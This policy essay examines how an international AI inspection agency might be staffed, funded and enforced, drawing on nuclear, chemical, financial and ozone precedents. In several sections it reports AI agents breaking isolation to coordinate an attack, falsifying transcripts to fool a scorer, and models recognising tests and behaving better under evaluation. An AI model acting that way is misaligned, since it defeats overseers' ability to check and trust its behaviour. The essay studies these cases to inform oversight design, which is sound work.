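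| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards department | About 900, including nearly 300 inspectors | About €150 million | Inspects nuclear material under binding agreements |
| OPCW | About 500 | About €80 million | Inspects declared chemical sites, and others if a member requests a challenge inspection |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | About £66 million | None over developers |
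| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably a few dozen | About $10 million | None over developers |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 | €46.5 million in initial funding | Can demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers |

The two inspectorates have rights of entry but little experience with frontier models, while the British and American institutes have that experience but cannot demand access. Of these bodies, only the EU AI Office has both some technical staff and legal power over developers. The law it enforces also relies on national authorities, which member states have been slow to designate. Rost cites a finding that 14 of the 27 had designated none by the deadline.

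Low public-sector pay makes hiring harder. In 2025, the UK institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, and the usual salary cap for US civil servants was $195,200. Leading AI companies commonly advertised research posts at over $300,000, not including shares. Some people will accept less for public work, as the UK institute's staff have, but an agency would have to keep finding them. The IAEA follows the UN's common pay scales. An AI agency could set its own pay scales, as the International Monetary Fund does, if its members agreed to pay some inspectors more than many of their own senior officials.

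### How many inspectors would it need?

An agency that kept four inspectors on duty day and night at each of 100 data centres would need about 2,000 inspectors, roughly seven times as many as the IAEA has. A week has 168 hours, so filling each of the 400 posts would take 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. If each inspector cost $200,000 a year, including travel and support, the agency would spend $400 million a year on them.

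Governments could afford that, since the chips for the single training run in the earlier example would cost more than twice as much. The number of sites matters more. Koopmanschap and Barten give an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. The agency would need between 6,700 and 26,500 people to put the same four posts at every one.

Cameras and seals could replace most of the inspectors. Sending four inspectors to each of the 100 sites for three days a month would take 14,400 inspector-days a year. If each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, about 144 would be enough. But the agency would no longer have people at the sites at all times, so a state would have more time to tamper with the equipment between visits.

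Examining models takes fewer people, but their skills are much rarer. An agency would need 66 examiners to place six at each of the eleven developers near the frontier, and 330 to place thirty at each. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary film's claim that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety. That figure looks too low, but even if the true number were several times higher, hiring 330 examiners would mean hiring a large part of the field.

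### What one investigation took

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives a better idea of the work than these estimates do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry's findings and methods. OpenAI had set thousands of AI agents to break into test software and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

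Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two days, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had over 70,000 messages and files, and they interviewed nine researchers.

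The extra visits changed their understanding of basic facts. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If the inquiry had ended after the two days first planned, they might have unknowingly published a misleading account.

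The records were too long for anyone to read in full, as many transcripts ran to millions of text fragments. If the average was 2 million, a person reading 20,000 fragments an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 72 working years, to read them all. The team therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

Those agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Others described malicious acts too charitably. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They found no instance of this, but doubted that they would have noticed one.

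The agreed questions left out much of what an agency would want to know, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. The team could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The team also could not rule out that agents had altered some records undetected.

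In late July, just before this inquiry began, METR said that investigators in a thorough inquiry should be able to run every model involved, recreate the incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI granted only part of this, although Wijk and colleagues praised its openness and help.

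The investigators also admitted that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they knew a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. This affected some of their decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any voluntary inspector would feel this pressure, but an agency with a legal right to return would feel less of it. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes whether or not the airline invites it.

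### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when an inspector tests it, a problem that does not arise when weighing uranium. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy and changed their behaviour.

This can make a dangerous model look much safer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises four tests in five. It will misbehave in only 2 per cent of tests. Inspectors who ran 100 tests would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model could not recognise tests, the chance would be about 0.003 per cent. More tests would help unless the model recognised every one.

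The agents in the July attack behaved in a related way. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands, all of them small experiments, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI had apparently never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

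Inspectors can partly get round this by using records of ordinary work, which a model is less likely to treat as a test. They can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a problem. Rost doubts that even full access to weights and training logs would solve the problem. In the July case, though, the transcripts revealed the plan to deceive the scorer, often in plain words. Later models might not write such plans down. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will examine whether reasoning of this kind would be detectable in OpenAI's models, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

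### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see training records and talk to engineers instead of testing a finished model from outside.

Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions. METR may challenge a redaction in public. It cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports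 that other evaluators will start with narrower access, and that those in the lowest of three tiers will need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes this argument in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He contrasts them with the teams of examiners who work permanently inside large banks. His company sells security services, but METR's experience at OpenAI supports his view.

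OpenAI's programme is more limited. In September it published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own controls.
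- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and correct training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves each of Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will at least disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

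Assessors also have limited contact with staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told the station's network that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

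The restrictions matter most when an employee knows something that isn't in the documents. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An inspecting agency would have to start by checking that. It could model its terms on METR's at Anthropic, but would need them written into law.

### Other ways to find the people

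Accredited private auditors could add staff quickly. The US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, took a similar approach in February 2025 when it chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI argued in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities. Four months later, Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, which gave one of the largest developers a stake in a company chosen to test developers. An accrediting agency would need the power to withdraw approval when an auditor's ownership changed.

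Secondments from AI developers would give an agency current knowledge. An engineer who had spent last year training a frontier model would know where a developer might hide something. But an engineer who expected to return to the company being inspected would have reason to go easy on it, and one from a competitor might learn too much about its work. The agency could keep secondees off inspections of their employer and its closest rivals, and use them mostly to write tests and train permanent staff.

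AI tools could relieve the shortage, and inspectors already use simple ones. According to Krawec, the IAEA's database of public reports uses AI to rank entries by likely relevance, and an analyst then confirms or discards each one. That works because a person can check an entry in moments. The July transcripts took far longer to check, so METR's team had to trust much of the analysis.

An agency could make such tools safer by running models from at least two developers, neither under inspection, and investigating where their answers differed. It could also plant known violations in the records and count how many the tools found. If they found only 12 of 20, inspectors would know not to treat a clean report as proof of compliance. The agency could keep the evidence away from other developers by running an open-weight model on its own servers, though that model would probably be some months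 behind the one under inspection.

National institutes already have many of the experts needed. Accascina suggests that the UN could begin with a small evaluation unit, built from existing resources such as its International Computing Centre, and ask developers to extend to it the voluntary agreements they have with Britain and the United States. This would cost little and give other countries a share in the results. But the unit would compete with the national institutes for experts and would have no right to insist on access. Cooperation between institutes is also fragile. Rost notes that the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing, even though its partners were mostly allies.

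### Clearance, nationality and conflicts of interest

Good internal rules can reduce the risk that inspectors leak company secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few METR staff may know. This limits how much any one person could leak. An agency could do the same, but its inspectors would work for an organisation whose member states included rivals of the country they were inspecting.

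Security clearances do not solve this, because each government issues its own, and neither China nor the United States would accept the other's as proof that an inspector was trustworthy. Under the IAEA's system, a state can refuse a particular inspector, and Iran used this right in 2023 to exclude several of the agency's most experienced people. An AI agency would probably have to allow refusals too, but it could cap the number each year so that a state could not keep rejecting candidates until only the least capable remained.

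National law could also block inspectors' access to models. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, the order as described included no exception for foreign inspectors. A treaty would have to exempt inspectors from such orders and from export controls on technical information. Otherwise, an agency could lose access to a model just as a government became worried about it.

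Conflicts of interest are easier to manage, but the current arrangements have several. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, but they use computing power it provides.

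Companies could instead pay a compulsory fee to the agency, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would declare their investments and wait a year or two before joining a company they had examined. This wait would make the job less attractive to people with offers from several laboratories, so the agency would have to compensate them for it.

Inspectors' nationality causes the most difficulty where they need to see the most. One compromise would be to let international teams count chips and check records, while a national institute examined the model itself with one or two foreign observers present. The observers could watch the institute choose and run its tests, but could not take any data away. They would need enough expertise to notice if the institute had chosen easy tests.

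## What would happen after a breach was found

International inspectorates have far more power to find a breach than to stop one. The IAEA can measure uranium and declare that a state has broken its agreement, but the only penalties it can impose are withdrawing technical help and suspending a member's privileges. The OPCW has similar limits. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that both depend on governments for harsher action, and governments' responses have varied widely from case to case.

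### North Korea and Syria before the IAEA

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two undeclared waste sites, and North Korea refused. On 1 April, about seven weeks after the request, the IAEA's Board of Governors found the country in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

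The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that month, 13 years after the first referral. The European Union still denies North Korea the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state (European External Action Service, *EU Statement*), but the country has carried out six nuclear tests.

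Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in September 2007, before the IAEA knew about it. Syria levelled the site and never fully answered the agency's questions. The inspectors were right about the reactor, but when the Board found Syria in breach in June 2011 and reported it to the Council, the Council did nothing. The case stayed open until after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. They saw workers dig up 73 tonnes of uranium metal at a site Syria had never declared. On 9 September 2026 the Board closed the case without a dissenting vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026).

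### Iran

Iran has been through the whole procedure twice. An opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, the Board reported it to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The sanctions led to negotiations and, in 2015, to a deal in which Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Enforcement had worked until the United States, one of the enforcers, withdrew from the deal in 2018. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA confirmed Iran was still complying at first after the withdrawal. Iran cut back its compliance as American sanctions grew.

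In the second case, the IAEA had been investigating traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared since 2018. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in breach. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Some of the inspectors returned after negotiations. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The dates come from the text of a later IAEA report that Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published in November 2026.

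A new war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran that month because of the conflict, and resumed them around the start of June only at the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026). Later in June, American and Iranian negotiators signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected wider inspections to follow (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but none followed at the bombed sites.

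The Board referred Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case, by 23 votes to three, with Russia, China and Niger against. It had already put off this compulsory step three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because he expected Russia and China to block any pressure at the Council (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

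By late November, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Four Western governments told the Board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador had said in September that safe access was materially impossible (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

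The strikes wrecked Iran's enrichment plants, but their most serious result is that inspectors no longer know for certain where the uranium is. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has been unable to check. It can no longer conclude that Iran has diverted none of its declared material, Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports, though this does not show that Iran has diverted any. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result, since it would destroy the chips but not a copy of the model weights kept somewhere else.

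### Syria and Russia before the chemical weapons body

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb. Within a year the OPCW had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals from the country, but Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying those responsible.

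In 2018 the OPCW's members got round the veto by voting, by a large majority, to let the organisation itself identify who had carried out an attack. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force in 2020, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. They could do little more alone, because harsher measures needed the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria.

Russia's record is a better guide to how a great power would fare. After someone used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical within weeks. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council, and in 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions. That year, Wasil and colleagues wrote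 that the OPCW had opened no official investigation, because it considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". The OPCW later confirmed a riot-control agent in samples from the front, but its experts had no mandate to say who had used it.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request a challenge inspection of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop the inspection. No member has ever requested one. An AI treaty could include an equally strong right, and governments might still be too afraid of retaliation to use it.

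### What the agencies achieved anyway

Wasil thinks the agencies are still useful despite these failures. Their inspectors gave governments evidence that a rival could not easily dismiss as propaganda, and the agreements produced long periods of fairly good compliance between crises. He thinks an AI agreement could succeed even if it held for only 10 or 30 years, because researchers might learn enough in that time to build advanced AI safely. His argument works better for a treaty that pauses dangerous work than for a permanent inspectorate.

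Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about it. The remaining dispute was over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspectors are much worse at establishing intentions than at measuring enrichment. Brundage still favours an IAEA for AI. He credits the original with helping to keep nuclear power safe and nuclear weapons away from terrorists, and he thinks the 2015 deal might have prevented the crisis if it had survived.

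Part of that credit is doubtful. Brundage says there has been no accident on the scale of Chernobyl since 1986. Fukushima received the same top rating in 2011, although it released much less radiation. It is also hard to show how many accidents or thefts the IAEA prevented. The evidence for its inspections is firmer, because Iran's accounts can be compared with the agency's measurements. After the inspections stopped, even governments with excellent intelligence services could not say where all the uranium was.

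### Vetoes and borrowed powers

A referral only puts a case before the Security Council. Sanctions require nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. A meeting is easier to arrange because those five countries can't veto procedural decisions. The Council discussed Iran on 27 October 2026 after an 11-to-two vote, with Russia and China against, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that Grossi asked for access and Iran's representative complained about the Council's silence on the strikes.

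The negotiators of the 2015 deal had tried to prevent a veto from blocking sanctions. If a party complained that Iran had broken the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in 2025. Russia and China replied that the move had no legal force and treated the sanctions as over.

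On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on Iran, although 11 Security Council members voted for it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United States then said it would work towards an independent, multilateral monitoring panel, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). An AI treaty could copy the snapback's automatic penalties, for instance by making access to new chips expire unless members renewed it. The Iranian case suggests that such penalties still depend on countries to carry them out, even though no vote is needed to impose them.

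Inspectorates also rely on governments for intelligence. American satellite pictures helped the IAEA make its case against North Korea in 1993. Israel had similar evidence about Syria but chose to bomb rather than go to the IAEA first. An AI agency looking for an undeclared data centre would need such help, and a government could withhold it to protect its sources or an ally.

The same exchange of information can frighten the state under inspection, because a register of data centres that helps inspectors could also help an attacker choose targets. No public evidence shows that the Board's finding of June 2025 caused the attack that began the next day, but a government considering an AI agency will notice the timing. It may want the other members to promise not to attack declared sites, and they may refuse.

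### Who holds the levers over AI

An AI agency would have the following powers only if governments lent them. The times are rough estimates of how soon each would affect a developer after a government decided to act.

| Lever | Who holds it | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a developer to stop | The government of the country where it works | Hours or days |
| Cutting off rented chips | Governments with authority over cloud companies, mainly the United States | Days |
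| Refusing new chips, parts and maintenance | United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Months or years |
| Closing a market to its products | United States, European Union, China and other large importers | Months |
| Freezing assets and blocking payments | United States, with the European Union, Britain and Japan | Weeks or months |
| Sabotage or attack | United States, China, Russia, Israel and a few others | Hours, after any preparation |

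Brundage thinks the small number of suppliers makes chips easier to monitor than nuclear material. Having so few suppliers would also let a few governments punish most offenders without asking the Security Council. ASML's machines need regular servicing, so the Dutch government could gradually disable a chip factory by blocking that servicing, as well as refuse it new equipment.

Refusing to sell a developer more chips does little about the ones it already has. If a tenth of the 29,000 chips in the earlier training example failed each year and were not replaced, about 21,000 would still work after three years. The developer could use them to finish several more training runs of the same size, though each would take longer. Smuggling would weaken the penalty further. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, as it did during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States.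 It refines most of the world's supply.

The United States holds or shares every lever in the table, so its support is almost indispensable. The penalties an agency could threaten would therefore depend heavily on who was the US president.

### When the offender is a leading power

The hardest case is a permanent member of the Security Council that is also a leading AI developer, which today means the United States or China. An agency's board could still find it in breach by majority vote, as the IAEA's did with Iran over Russian and Chinese objections. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would rule this out, because its council acts by consensus between the two countries. In the Security Council, the accused state could veto any sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

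The response would depend largely on whether the government was behind the breach. If a company breaks the rules on its own, its government has all the powers it needs to stop it and may welcome the agency's evidence. In June 2026, a single order from Washington took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. If the government is running or protecting the project, outsiders can't rely on it to use those powers and are left with penalties that a great power can survive.

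The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how badly enforcement can fail. The country was a permanent member of the UN Security Council and one of the three official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it secretly employed more than 50,000 people to make weapons that the convention banned. The treaty had no inspectors, and the programme came to light only when a scientist defected in 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow in private, but there were no international sanctions. Inspectors might have found the programme sooner, but it is hard to see who would have punished the Soviet Union for it.

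Two rivals can still punish each other by ceasing to comply. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both said they would continue to respect the limits on warheads, although neither could check any longer. If one power broke an AI agreement, the other could respond in the same way by resuming training. This threat is credible because the other power would lose little by carrying it out and would need nobody's permission. But it deters only a government that prefers mutual restraint to a race, and carrying it out would end that restraint.

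### Years, months and minutes

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| North Korea, from the request for access to referral, 1993 | 7 weeks |
| Iran, from exposure to first referral, 2002 to 2006 | About 3½ years |
| Syria, from air strike to referral, 2007 to 2011 | 3 years and 9 months |
| Iran, from investigation to second referral, 2018 to 2026 | About 8 years |
| The training run in the earlier example | 100 days |
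| Copying Mistral Large 4 over a fast connection | 14 minutes |

North Korea's case shows that a determined board can act within weeks. Elsewhere, most of the delay came from obstruction by the accused state or from governments hoping for a diplomatic solution. Iran's second referral took 15 months, counting only from the finding of a breach, which is enough time for four consecutive 100-day training runs.

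Suppose inspectors confirm on day 10 that a declared data centre is carrying out a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The government concerned could stop it within days. If the inspectors had to wait seven weeks for a referral, the run would be almost 60 per cent complete before the Security Council met. A low limit is harder still to enforce in time, because this run would pass the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues on its first day. Stopping the run on day 10 would still leave a partly trained model on the disks, and inspectors could not be sure they had found every copy.

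Brundage borrows "breakout time" from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country needs to make a weapon after deciding to. The 2015 deal kept Iran's breakout time at about a year. He thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, minutes or seconds, though the worst might take months. An agency has time to negotiate only when the change takes months.

A new data centre takes many months to build and fill with chips, so governments could stop one if they found it early. They could also shut down a hosted model, or close the accounts behind a distillation campaign before it was complete. A secret training run is much harder to stop, because inspectors may not discover it until it has finished. Publishing or stealing weights takes almost no time. Afterwards, governments can punish whoever did it and restrict large services that use the model, but they can't undo the copying.

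When a breach cannot be reversed, a penalty is useful mainly as a deterrent. The penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain. If a developer expects to make $1 billion from a breach and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, only a penalty above $5 billion would make the breach unprofitable on average. The European Union's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in most cases, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. Open publication is easier to deter than theft, because publishers normally identify themselves. But a fine of any size may fail to deter a government that thinks a stolen model will decide a war.

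### Penalties that worked without an army

The Financial Action Task Force publishes a grey list of countries with weak controls on money laundering and a black list of the worst. It has no inspectors with a right of entry and cannot fine anyone, but banks respond to the lists by asking more questions about payments to a listed country or by stopping them. An International Monetary Fund paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) examined 89 emerging and developing economies and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, or about $30 billion for an economy of $400 billion. The exact figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that frighten investors.

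Governments do respond to being listed. Pakistan went on the grey list in June 2018 and came off in October 2022, after completing 34 required reforms. The United Arab Emirates came off after about two years. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listing also made countries more likely to adopt the required laws against terrorist financing. But passing a law does not show that there is less dirty money, and North Korea and Iran spent years on the black list without meeting the task force's demands. Russia is the most relevant exception. The task force suspended its membership in February 2023, but by late 2025 had not put it on either list, despite Ukraine's requests.

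The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further in using trade restrictions. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to stop trading in them with non-members. Countries that stayed out would lose suppliers and export markets, while those that joined could get help from a common fund. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals. The effect of the trade restrictions is hard to separate from that of the fund and the arrival of affordable substitutes.

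The protocol changed the behaviour of two permanent members of the Security Council. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline. The protocol's other members restricted Russia's exports of the banned chemicals and made financial help depend on progress, and Russia stopped producing the main ones in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

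Both cases are encouraging, but Russia needed the money and China was policing factories that had broken its own law. Neither government thought the chemicals would give it a decisive advantage over a rival. Many officials in Washington and Beijing believe frontier AI would, and frontier AI has no cheap substitute. The ozone layer could also recover after five years of cheating, but five years would be more than enough to train a forbidden model and copy it widely.

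The protocol's members also met a problem that would affect the trade limits Trager and colleagues propose. They considered banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers would have the same difficulty with a product designed by an uncertified AI model, but they could stop a shipment of chips much more easily. An agency could therefore copy much of what worked in finance and ozone policy when dealing with countries that need foreign chips, banks and customers. It could begin by publishing a list of those that failed its standards.

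## Would rival powers agree to an agency?

Governments spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because inspections would show their rivals more than whether they are complying. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can show that it is keeping its word by allowing inspections.

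### Why rivals refuse inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. The first state will keep a deal only if cheating would, on average, cost it more than it gained. For a deal without inspectors, and ignoring a small discount for later payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by not competing, which is also the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheating state gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying.

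As an invented example, suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right-hand side is then 4, and the deal holds if the watching state has at least a one-in-three chance of noticing cheating. If G, the prize for cheating, doubles to 100, that chance must rise to 89 per cent. Above 110, the deal fails even if detection is certain. A government that expects superintelligence to settle its rivalry for good is in effect giving G a very large value.

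Inspectors make cheating easier to detect, but the watching state must not learn so much that it would do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the deal. If inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal that much, no deal is possible, even between two governments that would both prefer one.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no banned weapons. It believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered the building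 of large warships, which spies could check without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons may cite espionage as a convenient objection, so the historical records could overstate its importance. But the pattern of what states did agree to is stronger evidence that concern about espionage mattered.

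An AI inspection would expose different things in each country. In the United States, it might reveal the methods that keep American companies ahead. In China, it might reveal how few advanced chips the country has, or how many of them were smuggled in, a weakness similar to the one Britain wanted to hide. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that technology with civilian and military uses is especially hard to control when inspectors can't easily tell the uses apart and when both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. Inspectors have to see more if the uses are hard to distinguish, and they learn more that they shouldn't if the technology is so widely used. AI seems to present both problems, since the same data centre can serve a bank and an army. Methods for checking computations without revealing them matter politically because they could improve detection without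 adding as much exposure.

A leading power could also lose its lead by agreeing to an agency. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there. Suspicion about motives makes agreement harder. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that states pursue in arms talks (disarmament, stability and advantage) and shows that the Nixon administration combined them in its 1972 missile-defence treaty with the Soviet Union. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to cap training was meant to keep China second, and an American official could suspect that a Chinese proposal for a pause was meant to let China catch up.

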